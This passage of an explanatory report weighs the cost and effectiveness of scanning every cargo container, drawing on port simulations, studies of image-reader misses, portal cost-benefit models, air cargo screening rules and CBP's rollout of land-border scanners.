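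Real ports are harder to manage than the formula suggests because containers arrive in bursts. At the two large terminals in the next study, the number arriving could change as much as fivefold from one hour to the next.

### A simulation of two terminals

*Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011) uses records from two of the world's largest container terminals to estimate how bad the congestion would be. The records cover more than 900,000 containers over one month in autumn 2006, and show when each container entered and left and whether it was going to the United States. US-bound containers made up about 13 percent of the traffic at Terminal A and 31 percent at Terminal B.

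Inspections had hardly affected these movements, so the records could serve as a baseline. Bakshi and colleagues added simulated inspections to the records and counted a container as delayed if its inspection finished after the time it had actually been loaded. They also recorded the length of the queues.

The first simulation modeled the method used at Container Security Initiative ports. Staff choose a container about 24 hours before loading, pull it out of the stack and take it to a central station, where the inspection takes 20 minutes on average. The table shows the results with one station at each terminal.

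| Terminal | Share of US-bound containers inspected | Inspected containers that missed their loading time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Almost none |
| A | 5% | 16% |
| A | 7% | Over 99% |
| B | 1% | Few |
| B | 1.5% | 13% |
| B | 2% | Nearly all |

At Terminal A the station was fully occupied at an inspection rate of 7 percent, so at 5 percent it must have been busy a little over 70 percent of the time. The formula for steady arrivals would then predict an average wait of about an hour, but in the simulation the delayed containers missed their loading times by nearly seven hours on average. Much of the difference arose because work reached the station in bursts.

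A second station doubled the rate each terminal could handle. If the rate kept rising in proportion, inspecting every US-bound container would take about 20 stations at Terminal A and 67 at Terminal B, at roughly $100 per inspection. Pulling thousands of containers out early would also slow the loading of ships, because terminals stack them in an order that suits the cranes. The simulation does not include this delay.

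Bakshi and colleagues then simulated a faster method. Every container, whatever its destination, spends 25 seconds passing through a radiation portal and an X-ray portal as it arrives at the terminal. About 6 percent set off an alarm and spend another 90 seconds, on average, going through a more sensitive pair of machines. A slower, more powerful X-ray machine is available for the few that remain suspicious.

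With four pairs of portals at the gate and five at the quay, Terminal A could scan everything without delaying any US-bound container. The queue at the gate averaged less than one truck, and 99 percent of the time it had no more than 15. The longest queue was 145 trucks, which could block the roads around a port. With three pairs at the gate, the 99th percentile rose from 15 trucks to 161. The fourth pair would cost $4.25 million. Bakshi and colleagues thought an appointment system for trucks could smooth out the worst peaks.

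The cost came to about $3 per container at each terminal when spread over all its traffic. If it were spread over only US-bound containers, it would be about $23 each at Terminal A and $8 at Terminal B. Both figures are far below CBO's $80 to $220, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because both terminals are exceptionally busy and their figures leave out the cost of land.

Bakshi and colleagues expected terminal operators to buy the equipment themselves, as protection against the chaos that would follow an attack. The operators could then recover the cost from all their customers, not only those who trade with the United States.

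### The 25-second assumption

The low cost depends on using a computer to flag suspicious images. In the trials, officers read the images themselves. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledged the difference but judged that the technology, though still in pilot testing, was progressing well.

CBP was less confident. Its deputy head, Jayson Ahern, told a Senate hearing that without such software, reading millions of images at three to five minutes each would require an enormous staff, according to FreightWaves' *SFI report throws cold water on box scan law*.

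An officer can read a container's image after the truck has driven on, because containers at Terminal A stayed for nearly four days on average. If each truck had to wait at the portal for a three-minute reading, the nine pairs of portals could handle 180 containers an hour. Arrivals at the two terminals averaged 500 to 600 an hour, so the queue would never clear. If trucks don't wait, slow reading would require more readers but not more portals. However, by the time a reader spots something, the container may be at the bottom of a stack.

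Ports also had not tried scanning large numbers of containers at the quay, which the simulation assumes will work. How often each type of machine misses a weapon is classified. Bakshi and colleagues relied on Charles Massey, a security consultant who had managed port security work at Sandia National Laboratories, to choose the equipment and estimate inspection times and alarm rates. Their results are good evidence that fast portals need not congest a large terminal, but they cannot establish how many weapons those portals would catch.

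### How many people would it take?

As a rough illustration, reading 12 million images a year at five minutes each would take one million hours. A full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year, so the job would need about 570 readers. At three minutes per image, it would need about 340.

That is fewer than Ahern's warning might suggest, but it assumes that the readers work in one pool and always have an image waiting. Keeping one reader on duty around the clock takes about five people. Doing this at each of the 453 ports would take nearly 2,300 people, and those at the smallest ports would have about three images a day to read. Central reading is therefore much cheaper, and the trials showed that officers in Virginia could view scans from Pakistan. Even a central office would need spare staff for busy hours, just as a port needs spare scanners. European customs experts told the Commission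 that new readers take about a year to gain enough experience.

Investigating alarms could easily take more work than reading the images. If readers found something suspicious in 2 percent of containers, officers would have to do 240,000 further examinations a year. If each examination took four people two hours, that would add 1.9 million hours, or the work of about 1,100 people, nearly twice the number of readers. On these assumptions, cutting the alarm rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would save almost as much labour as having a computer read every image.

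Foreign customs officers would have to do most of these examinations, because the containers would still be abroad. Their governments would have to pay for the work or persuade the United States to pay.

### What a delay costs, and what happened in Albania

Estimates of the cost of a day's delay vary enormously. The Commission calculated that one extra day for European goods bound for the United States would cost about €6.6 million a year, which is one day's interest on the value of the goods at an annual rate of 5 percent. It warned that this could be far too low for a factory waiting for parts. The US National Association of Manufacturers said that each day of delay to US imports would cost $5.67 billion a year. At the same rate, a day's interest would reach that figure only if the goods were worth $41 trillion, so the manufacturers must have been counting much more than tied-up capital.

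Even a complete stoppage may cost less than the value of the goods it delays. In an earlier study, CBO estimated that closing the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach for a week would reduce US production by $65 million to $150 million a day. The two ports handled about $500 million of containerised imports a day in 2004.

Albania's customs service used to search a large share of imports, then began to choose shipments by risk. The share it physically inspected fell from 42 percent in 2007 to 12 percent in 2012, according to *Does trade facilitation facilitate trade?*, a World Bank blog post on an early version of the research. By 2024 the share had fallen to 6.57 percent, the Albanian broadcaster Scan TV reported from customs data.

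*Trade Effects of Customs Reform* (Fernandes, Hillberry and Mendoza Alcántara, 2021) studied how the change affected trade. Officers pick suspicious shipments to inspect, so the study used only the variation in inspections that was close to random. It found that fewer inspections led to significantly more imports, with the largest increases among goods and routes that appeared least often in the data. Revenue from tariffs and other border taxes grew in line with the declared value of imports. The study found no compelling evidence that importers cheated more, perhaps because most of Albania's imports were tariff-free.

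The early version estimated that the reform had about the same effect on imports as a tariff cut of 0.36 percentage points and saved traders about $12 million in 2012. That gain is modest but worthwhile for a small country.

The two versions disagree about the cause. The researchers first attributed the growth in trade to shorter and more predictable clearance times, but in the published version Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect of inspections was virtually independent of both the length and the predictability of clearance times. Importers may have been avoiding other burdens of a physical search, such as unpacking, damaged goods or dealings with officials, but the result does not show which of these mattered.

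Albania is a poor guide to the cost of scanning queues because its officers searched goods by hand, while most containers under full scanning would only pass through a machine. The evidence applies more directly to containers that set off an alarm and have to be opened. Their owners could face real costs even if the port had enough scanners to prevent queues.

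## How much more would be found if every container were scanned?

Scanning every container would find many of the items that targeting misses, but how many depends on how often people recognise them in the scans. Laboratory experiments suggest that people get worse at this as the items become rarer, and almost all containers hold nothing suspicious. Whether the extra finds would be worth the money depends mainly on how likely and how costly an attack is.

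### Coverage and detection

The chance of catching an item is the product of two other chances:

chance of catching it = chance that inspectors scan its container × chance that the scan reveals it

Suppose that 100,000 containers arrive and 100 of them hold drugs. The table compares three invented policies. A quick scan reveals half of the drug loads and a careful scan reveals 90 percent.

| Policy | Containers scanned | Drug loads scanned | Drug loads found | Scans per find |
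|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everything quickly | 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Scan a few carefully, chosen by a weak score | 4,000 | 10 | 9 | 444 |
| Scan a few carefully, chosen by a strong score | 4,000 | 60 | 54 | 74 |

Full scanning finds more than five times as many loads as the weak score, but it takes 25 times as many scans. It finds slightly fewer loads than the strong score does. With these figures, targeting finds more loads than full scanning only if the score picks out more than about 56 percent of the drug loads (50 divided by 90). CBP's own measurements, 20 percent at best, give no reason to think its score is near that level.

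A port can also combine the two approaches. In the faster method that Bakshi and colleagues simulated, every container gets a quick scan, and only those that set off an alarm get a slower one. Because the slower scan clears up false alarms, the port can make the quick scan more sensitive. If the quick scan flags 70 of the 100 drug loads along with 6,000 harmless containers, and the slower scan reveals 90 percent of those loads, inspectors find 63, more than under any of the three policies in the table. They would still miss the 30 loads that the quick scan didn't flag, because those containers don't get the slower scan.

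### What the machines register

Plutonium and certain types of uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* explains, but a radiation portal detects only the radiation that escapes the cargo and any shielding. Harmless goods can emit radiation too. *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) cites a field test of about 163,000 container trucks in which 1.4 percent gave gamma readings at least 15 percent above the natural background. If a port makes its portals more sensitive, it will catch weaker sources but also have more alarms from harmless goods to investigate.

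An imaging machine measures how much of its beam passes through the cargo. The image shows only shapes and densities, which someone has to interpret. Some cargo is too dense for the beam or too jumbled to interpret, so officers have to open the container. Wein and colleagues listed the share of such containers among the main uncertainties in planning an inspection system.

Nearly every container already passes through a radiation portal when leaving a US port. Checking for radiation abroad would therefore find a weapon sooner, but not much more often. Most of the additional finds would have to come from imaging, including all additional drug finds, because a portal cannot detect drugs.

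An officer can miss an object that is visible in a scan. According to Wein and colleagues, this happened in the ABC News test with depleted uranium, where a later look at the gamma-ray image clearly showed the object. They thought that a core group of people well trained to read scans, with an archive of old ones, would do better. But in 2006 the government was discarding its scans and was reluctant to teach readers what a nuclear weapon might look like.

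### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether rarity makes people miss targets by giving untrained volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varying how often a target appeared. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and tumours in mammograms.

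Earlier research suggested that people overlook rare signals, but those signals were brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, so looking away at the wrong moment doesn't fully explain a miss. Habit may be part of the reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer that there is no target start giving that answer faster, sometimes before they have found a target that is there.

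Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and in US Transportation Security Administration officers, who screen air passengers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Rarity is not the only possible cause of these misses, since a tumour can be faint and a bag cluttered.

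A reader of cargo images would see targets even less often. At five minutes per image, one person reads about 21,000 images a year. If one container in 1,000 holds drugs, about 21 of those images show drugs. If one container in 12 million held a nuclear weapon, almost no reader would see one in an entire career. Experiments with targets in 1 percent of images cannot show how much worse people become at finding targets at such low rates. Cargo readers do have one advantage because they look for anything that doesn't match the manifest, and mismatches are presumably more common than drugs or weapons.

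Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs, slowing down their answers and putting several targets in one image. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and the searchers learned whether they were right. This method also made searchers report more targets that weren't there. At a port, officers would have to investigate each of those false alarms.

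Pairs working together in the experiment found no more targets than people searching alone. This is discouraging because two readers who each miss 30 percent of targets would both miss only 9 percent if their mistakes were independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are images with a known target that a supervisor slips into the day's work. Catch trials did no better than having two people screen each case.

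Other experiments suggest ways to help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity still affected them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation and deliberately inaccurate feedback also helped. False feedback would be hard to keep up in a customs service, because officers talk to the colleagues who open the containers.

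Full scanning makes drug loads rarer among the images. In the invented example, the strong score gives readers 60 drug loads in 4,000 images, or 1.5 percent, while full scanning gives them 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. The same readers may recognise a smaller share of the loads when they are rarer, so the 50 percent in the table could be optimistic. But full scanning would do worse than the weak score only if readers missed more than 91 percent of the loads.

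### A model of the whole inspection system

Wein and colleagues modelled a container carrying a nuclear weapon through 11 layers of security, from the shipper's own precautions to the last search at a US port. They treated it as a game in which the government first decides which containers to test, how to set the machines and how many staff to hire. The terrorists then choose the type of shipper and the method of concealment that give them the best chance. To keep cargo moving, the government must get 99 percent of containers through testing within six hours overseas and 95 percent within four hours in the United States.

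The model's best-known result is that testing only the containers flagged by ATS would catch a shielded weapon about 10 percent of the time. This follows almost entirely from two assumptions. Wein and colleagues gave the container's seal a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, and gave ATS a 5 percent chance of flagging the container if the shipper was not a trusted trader. Even if the later tests never fail, the chance of catching the weapon is then:

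1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 percent

If the terrorists use a trusted trader, the model assumes that ATS never flags the container but that the attempt to infiltrate the company fails 20 percent of the time. The chance of catching the weapon is then:

1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24 percent

More or better scanners cannot raise either figure, because the weapon is usually in a container that nobody tests. A better score would help only up to a point. If ATS flagged half of the weapons sent by ordinary shippers, the chance of catching one would be 52.5 percent in the model, but the terrorists would switch to a trusted trader, where the chance is 24 percent.

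Wein and colleagues said they chose these values somewhat arbitrarily and tried to err on the high side. CBP later measured 6.3 percent, which is close to their 5 percent, but it was not measuring weapons, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

To do much better, the government would have to test containers that ATS classifies as trusted and open those that the imaging machines cannot penetrate. Wein and colleagues estimated that a detection rate of at least 90 percent would cost roughly $2 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion overseas. Overseas testing would cost more because it would involve three times as many terminals, many of which worked three shifts a day instead of two.

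The overseas figure is more than three times CBO's later estimate of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year for scanning at all foreign ports. The cost of opening containers may explain much of the gap. In the model, a five-person team costs $400,000 a year and takes an hour on average to check a container, and this labour is the largest expense. Letting staff read several images at once, perhaps remotely, saves only 2 to 3 percent. More powerful X-ray machines, which can penetrate denser cargo, cut the total by about half because fewer containers have to be opened by hand.

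The high detection rates also depend on the assumption that readers notice everything an image can show. Wein and colleagues called this somewhat naive and gave the ABC shipment as a counterexample. If readers missed 30 percent of visible objects, as the volunteers did at 1 percent prevalence, the detection rate for imaging would be closer to 70 percent than to 100. The rate for containers that officers open would fall less.

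For the same reason, the model can make an untested technology look impressive. Wein and colleagues modeled a hypothetical $100 seal that detects tampering 95 percent of the time. In the model, the seal raises the overall chance of detection above 95 percent for $200 million a year, a tenth of the cost of full testing in the United States. They warned that sophisticated terrorists would probably learn to defeat it.

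### When most alarms are false

Detection rates alone cannot show whether scanning is worth its cost. In *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America’s Ports*, Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis (2005) calculated how likely an attack would have to be to justify the added expense. They concluded that full scanning is worthwhile only if an attack is quite likely or would do very great damage. Even then, the land and labour required could make it infeasible unless the technology improved significantly. Their conclusion depends on the damage assumed and on the cost of each inspection, including space and staff.

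Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, asked the narrower question of whether the radiation portals that CBP already used at US ports were worth having. Their main case is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and does far less damage than a nuclear weapon. They assumed a loss of $40 billion per attack and a 10 percent chance that someone would try to smuggle in the material by container within ten years, or about one container in two billion.

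In their model, a portal check costs $6 per container and an inspection costs $600, including delays. The portal detects 80 percent of threats but sounds an alarm for 2.5 percent of harmless containers, mostly because of goods such as ceramic tiles. Scanning 10 billion containers would set off about 250 million alarms, of which four would be real. A second or third portal would not help much, because the tiles that set off one will usually set off the next.

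An inspection finds 90 percent of threats, and half of the threats that get through lead to an attack. The table below shows the expected costs per container, with the third row calculated from their assumptions.

| Policy | Portals and inspections | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No portal | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Portal, but nobody inspects after an alarm | $6 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
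| Portal, and officers inspect after every alarm | $21 | $2.80 | $23.80 |

With these values, the cheapest policy is to have no portals. Merrick and McLay then allowed for deterrence and found that portals are worth their cost if removing them would make an attempt at least 60 percent more likely. But that figure is for the policy in the second row, under which officers ignore the alarms, so the portals could deter only people who didn't know that. If officers inspect after every alarm, the threshold rises to about 140 percent.

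The paper also understates the value of inspections. Its decision tree assigns the same chance of an attack to containers that have passed inspection as to uninspected ones, even though inspections are supposed to find 90 percent of threats. Correcting this doesn't change the basic result, because most alarms are still false and expensive to investigate, but it does change the result for better equipment.

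Merrick and McLay concluded that the decision would not change if a portal sounded an alarm for only 1 percent of harmless radioactive goods instead of 80 percent, but by their own figures it would. After one alarm from such a portal, the chance of a threat is about one in 780,000. Letting the container go then carries an expected loss of about $25,600, far more than the $600 cost of an inspection. The total cost falls to about $9 per container, compared with $10 without portals, so reducing false alarms is enough to justify the portals even if they deter no one.

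The result also depends on the size of the loss. If an attack cost $1 trillion instead of $40 billion, with everything else the same, having no portals would cost $250 per container in expected losses, while portals with inspections would cost $91 in total. Portals with inspections become cheaper once the loss exceeds about $117 billion. But a nuclear weapon is much harder to obtain than the material for a dirty bomb, so raising the loss without also lowering the probability would need a good reason.

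Merrick and McLay found that the likelihood of a threat and the cost of an attack influenced the decision most. They also tried giving weight to the effect on support for terrorist groups, which might rise after a successful attack and fall after a failed one. Depending on the weights, the best number of portal checks per container ranged from none to five.

### The break-even chance of an attack

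The same reasoning can be applied to the mandate with very little arithmetic. CBO's estimate of $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years comes to $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year. Wein and colleagues cite an estimate of $1 trillion for the cost of a nuclear explosion at a major US port. Full scanning breaks even when:

yearly cost = reduction in the yearly chance of an attack × loss from an attack

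To break even, full scanning would have to reduce the annual chance of an attack by 0.12 to 0.32 percentage points, which is the cost of scanning divided by the loss from an attack. That means preventing one attack every 310 to 830 years on average. The table shows how much this depends on the loss.

| Loss from one attack | Reduction needed at $1.2 billion a year | Reduction needed at $3.2 billion a year |
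|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 3 points | 8 points |
| $100 billion | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.12 points | 0.32 points |

Merrick and McLay's figures don't justify the mandate for a dirty bomb that would cause a $40 billion loss. They put the chance of an attempt at about 1 percent a year, so even preventing every attempt would not reduce the risk by the required 3 percentage points. Only the threat of nuclear weapons, or benefits that this calculation leaves out, could justify full scanning. CBO noted one such benefit, that imaging every container would also help CBP find ordinary contraband.

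The calculation also leaves out some costs. RAND's commentary *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012) argued that the full cost far exceeds the cost of the equipment, because companies might change where they buy goods and which ports they use. The European Commission estimated the worldwide loss at €17 billion a year, which would raise the break-even point to roughly 2 percentage points, and even a fraction of that loss would exceed the cost of the scanners.

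Imaging every container on arrival in the United States would make many of the same finds for less money. It would need to reduce the risk by only 0.04 to 0.08 points to justify the added cost estimated by CBO, though it would not stop a weapon that went off in port before the scan.

### Smuggling by other routes

Suppose CBP now catches 10 percent of the nuclear weapons that arrive by container, full scanning would catch 80 percent, and every weapon that gets through is used. Full scanning would then prevent another 70 percent of attempted container attacks. To break even by reducing the yearly risk by 0.12 to 0.32 percentage points, the yearly chance of an attempt by container would have to be at least 0.17 to 0.46 percent.

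That assumes the terrorists have no alternative. If half of those the scanners would have stopped succeed by another route, the required annual chance of an attempt doubles to between 0.34 and 0.91 percent. If 90 percent do, it rises to between 1.7 and 4.6 percent, or one attempt every 22 to 58 years.

Kochems and Carafano (2006) argued in *One Hundred Percent Cargo Scanning and Cargo Seals*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, that another kind of ship or a private boat would be a more logical way to bring in a bomb than a container. They called full scanning an easily bypassed bottleneck that would give people a false sense of security. RAND's game theory analysis similarly suggested that other routes and the limits of detectors would severely restrict the effect of full scanning on a determined terrorist.

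This is a strong objection, but its force depends on how good the other routes are. If terrorists already prefer a private boat, scanning every container achieves little, because few of them would have used a container. If they prefer containers, the other routes are presumably riskier or harder for them, so some of the plots that scanning diverts will fail. Kochems and Carafano did not estimate how likely a weapon was to get through by any route. Wein and colleagues said that the matter could not be settled without such estimates, and left them for other research.

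### Can anyone know the probability?

There has never been a nuclear attack by shipping container, so we can't estimate the probability from past attacks. If such an attack has been possible for 70 years and its yearly chance has stayed the same, the rule used earlier for inspections that find nothing gives an upper bound of 3 divided by 70, or about 4 percent a year. That bound is far above the break-even range, but the true chance could also be practically zero. It would take more than 900 years without an attack to bring the upper bound down to 0.32 percent.

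Intelligence can narrow the range, but by an unknown amount. Merrick and McLay suggested that the effect of inspections on terrorists' decisions might be "unknowable, rather than just unknown". They recommended finding the value at which the best decision changes, then asking experts only whether they believe the true value is above or below it.

Someone who puts the chance of an attempt to smuggle in a nuclear weapon by container at one in 10,000 a year can reject the mandate without knowing how well the scanners work, because even perfect scanning would reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should favour the mandate on the figures above, even if nine in ten of the plots that scanning would stop succeed by another route. At around half a percent, the answer depends on how often image readers would recognise a weapon and how many terrorists would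 switch routes. Neither has been measured for a nuclear weapon in a container.

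## Where is every item already scanned or screened?

Nearly every container that leaves a US seaport passes through a radiation portal, and CBP images about 99 percent of the rail cargo that crosses the land borders. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says all cargo on passenger flights departing from US airports undergoes a physical check. CBP is trying to scan every car and truck at the land borders, but in January 2026 it was scanning only about one car in eight. Coverage has been highest where everything already had to pass one point, or where the government could refuse to let unchecked cargo travel.

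### How a radiation alarm works

CBP put its portals at the port exits, where trucks have to pass anyway. The standard model's plastic detector registers radiation but, as GAO explained, can't distinguish a harmless source such as ceramic tile from highly enriched uranium. When the alarm sounds, the truck goes to a separate inspection area, where an officer uses a handheld detector to identify the source.

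Almost all alarms come from harmless goods, such as tile and granite, which can contain natural uranium and thorium. Merrick and McLay's model assumed that 2.5 percent of harmless containers set off a portal, which would mean about 300,000 alarms a year among 12 million containers. At ten minutes each, these would take officers 50,000 hours a year, or about 29 full-time jobs. Staffing every exit takes more people than that, but the total is still small compared with the 340 to 570 people needed to read an image of every container, because officers deal only with the alarms.

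The Department of Homeland Security first tried to reduce false alarms with advanced spectroscopic portals, which were supposed to identify radioactive material as well as detect it. They cost much more than portals with plastic detectors, so Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary certified that they were significantly more effective. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) reported that preliminary tests showed the limits of the new technology.

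A cheaper solution was to change the settings on the existing portals. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, developed a more selective algorithm that ignores low-level radiation from ordinary goods. By January 2016 CBP had installed it at the top 26 seaports and 16 land crossings. Alarms fell by an average of 78 percent at the seaports and 44 percent at the crossings, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). A 78 percent cut would reduce the 300,000 alarms in the example to 66,000.

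Those percentages come from the laboratory itself, and they measure only how often the portals alarm. A portal can also alarm less often because it misses more weak sources, so a full assessment would need the detection rates before and after the change, which are not public.

GAO (2016) reported that the department had dropped a plan to replace its nearly 1,400 ageing portals, because studies suggested they could work until at least 2030. The department decided instead to upgrade only those at high-volume ports. According to HSToday, a later GAO review found that the new portals would arrive late and might not meet officers' needs. In tests, they had produced more false alarms than planned.

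### Cargo on passenger aircraft

The 2007 act that required every US-bound container to be scanned also required all cargo on passenger aircraft to be screened, half of it by February 2009 and the rest by August 2010. TSA reported meeting the 2010 deadline for flights within and from the United States.

In this part of the act, "screening" means a physical check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) lists the approved methods: X-rays, machines that detect explosives or traces of them, trained dogs, and a hand search combined with a manifest check. Reviewing the paperwork or confirming the shipper's identity does not count. The air cargo rule was therefore much stricter than CBP's screening of every sea container, although some of the approved methods are simple.

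TSA concluded that airlines could not do all the screening at the airport without large backlogs and flight delays. Wide-body aircraft carried 76 percent of domestic cargo shipments on passenger flights. They were a particular problem because they carry cargo on big pallets or in containers, and TSA had not approved any machine that could screen these fully loaded. An airline that received a loaded pallet might have to take it apart, search the boxes and rebuild it.

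TSA created the Certified Cargo Screening Program, which lets companies such as manufacturers, warehouses and freight forwarders (which combine goods from many shippers) check cargo before it reaches the airport. A manufacturer can search each box while packing it, which takes little extra work and no expensive machinery. Medicines and fresh food are also less likely to be damaged if the people who packed them search them.

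To join, a company must show that its building, staff and procedures meet TSA's standards. Some employees must pass a TSA security assessment. After checking cargo, the company must keep it secure until it reaches the airline, so that nobody can add a bomb. TSA or an approved firm re-examines each facility every three years. The airline remains responsible for ensuring that everything it loads has been checked.

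Fewer manufacturers joined than TSA had hoped. TSA wanted airlines, freight forwarders, and a combined group of shippers and independent screening companies each to check about a third of the cargo by weight. In March 2010 the combined group was checking 2 percent, while freight forwarders checked 32 percent and airlines and TSA 35 percent. The total had risen from 59 percent in February 2009 to 68 percent, or less than one percentage point a month. GAO doubted that it would reach 100 percent by August without disrupting trade.

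The partial target had made joining less urgent. While the law required checks on only half of the cargo, airlines could check loose boxes and leave pallets and large crates for later. Most airlines did not charge customers for the checks. A company that moved pallets and large crates therefore had little reason to buy equipment, even though its cargo would be the hardest to check once the full requirement took effect.

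From August 2010, all cargo had to be screened before it could fly on domestic passenger aircraft. TSA reported full coverage that month, up from 68 percent in March. But GAO pointed out in 2011 that TSA had no way to verify the data, which came from the companies doing the screening. The increase may well be real, since the rule gave companies a strong incentive to comply, but it also gave them a reason to overstate how much they had screened.

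The full requirement could also bring passenger flights closer to 100 percent screening by driving away cargo that is difficult to screen, without anyone checking it. Airline groups warned GAO that shippers might use trucks or cargo-only aircraft instead. The rule was also easier to enforce because only about 16 percent of US air cargo travelled on passenger aircraft. Importers of furniture from Asia have no comparable alternative to container ships.

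### What the auditors found in certified facilities

GAO visited a few companies in 2009 and found two that had misunderstood the rules. One freight forwarder believed it could check some cargo on certain days and none on others, although TSA required checks every day. Another had compiled its training on explosives detectors from material it found online. TSA promised clearer instructions.

Inspections had not kept up with the programme either. TSA planned two full inspections a year for each certified facility, which meant at least 1,166 for the 583 companies that had joined by March 2010. Inspectors would have had to at least double their pace to meet that target, and between a quarter and a third of facilities had never had a full inspection. Moving the searching out of the airport meant TSA had to supervise it at each facility, and by December 2011 there were more than 1,215 of them,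 according to TSA's *2011 Department Accomplishments and Day in the Life* (2011).

TSA estimated that the programme would cost industry $2.2 billion over ten years. At 2008 volumes, that is about five cents per pound of cargo on passenger flights within and from the United States. Costs differ widely between companies. A factory that searches boxes as it packs them may spend very little, but GAO reported that most small freight forwarders would probably find membership too expensive.

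Cargo on flights from abroad was harder to screen, for some of the same reasons that scanning was difficult in the overseas container trials. TSA did not expect to meet the 2010 deadline for inbound cargo, and it had only estimates of how much of it airlines were screening. It proposed a deadline of December 2011, but about a third of the airlines that commented feared serious disruption. TSA then moved the deadline to December 3, 2012, according to Air Cargo Next.

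CBP also uses its Automated Targeting System to assess inbound air cargo before loading. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* reported that officers manually reviewed less than 0.5 percent of shipments. Although the screening rule covers every shipment, airlines had not fully resolved the concern before departure for 138 of 309 sampled shipments that CBP had referred as high risk in fiscal 2017 and 2018.

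### Why trains are easier than cars

In fiscal 2024, about 3.6 million rail containers, 13 million commercial vehicles and 98.4 million passenger vehicles entered the United States by land. CBP images nearly all of the rail cargo, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025). Each train moves slowly through a scanner on the track while an officer looks at the images, and CBP can stop the train if the officer sees something odd. As of January 2025, 25 rail systems were enough to image nearly all of this cargo.

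Cars and trucks arrive in many lanes, and CBP traditionally scanned only those an officer had already picked out. In 2020 it began installing drive-through scanners in front of the inspection booths. Low-energy machines scan cars with the passengers inside. Larger machines for trucks use low-energy X-rays on the cab and stronger ones on the cargo, so drivers can stay in their seats. Officers in a separate command center read the image and tell the officer at the booth whether to send the vehicle for a closer inspection.

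The Securing America's Ports Act, which became law in January 2021, required CBP to plan for scanning all vehicles and rail containers at land crossings by 2027. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 5273, Securing America's Ports Act* (2020) noted that the bill required only a plan, though the law is often described as a mandate to scan everything. CBP can therefore scan less than 100 percent without breaking the law, so the law is weaker than the container mandate.

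The table shows the rates CBP has reported for the border with Mexico. The January 2026 figures come from a congressional hearing covered in FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. The article does not name the border, but it is presumably the same one.

| Date | Passenger vehicles scanned | Commercial vehicles scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 2% | 16% |
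| Fiscal 2024 | 8% | 27% |
| February 2025 | 9% | 32% |
| January 2026 | 13% | 37% |
| Goal for the end of fiscal 2026 | 40% | 70% |

Between February 2025 and January 2026, the rates rose by four and five percentage points. At that pace, they would have reached only about 16 and 41 percent by the end of the fiscal year on September 30, 2026. CBP was counting on 38 more scanners to raise them well above that. It had already lowered its goal for commercial vehicles from 90 to 70 percent.

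### Scanners without space, staff or power

GAO found that 52 of the 153 large scanners CBP planned for the land borders were fully operational in February 2025. Full coverage would take 434 scanners. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP had bought 150 fixed scanners but installed only 50 by the end of 2024, with 43 in storage. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report* gives some of the reasons, including lack of money, trouble leasing land, and interference with radiation portals.

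CBP had underestimated the cost of construction. In 2020 it expected to pay $1.3 million to install each truck scanner. By October 2024 it expected to pay $4.2 million to $9.7 million to install each remaining one. The purchase price of a scanner had barely changed, rising from $4.0 million to $4.3 million. Crossings needed new power lines, data connections and buildings for the image readers, and at one site in New Mexico the construction broke a water line.

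Installed scanners often stood idle. All four field offices that GAO visited said they did not always have enough officers to use them. At one crossing, some truck scanners went unused because CBP had not sent the extra staff needed to read the images. Scanners also broke down often. In fiscal 2024, only 51 percent of CBP's large scanners met the target of being available 95 percent of the time.

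CBP's plan left out nine crossings that together handle 38 percent of the passenger vehicles entering from Mexico, including San Ysidro in California, the busiest of all. CBP had not worked out where to put the scanners at three of the nine. GAO's Hilary Benedict said at the January 2026 hearing that CBP planned to add the missing scanners by the end of fiscal 2028, FedScoop reported. Drivers may also use a separate lane to avoid the scanner, and officers can then decide how to inspect them. A crossing could therefore fall short of 100 percent scanning even with scanners in all its remaining lanes.

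In June 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked CBP to explain the delays. MeriTalk reported that she acknowledged the agency had begun to install some of the stored equipment but said this was not enough.

### What the new scanners have found

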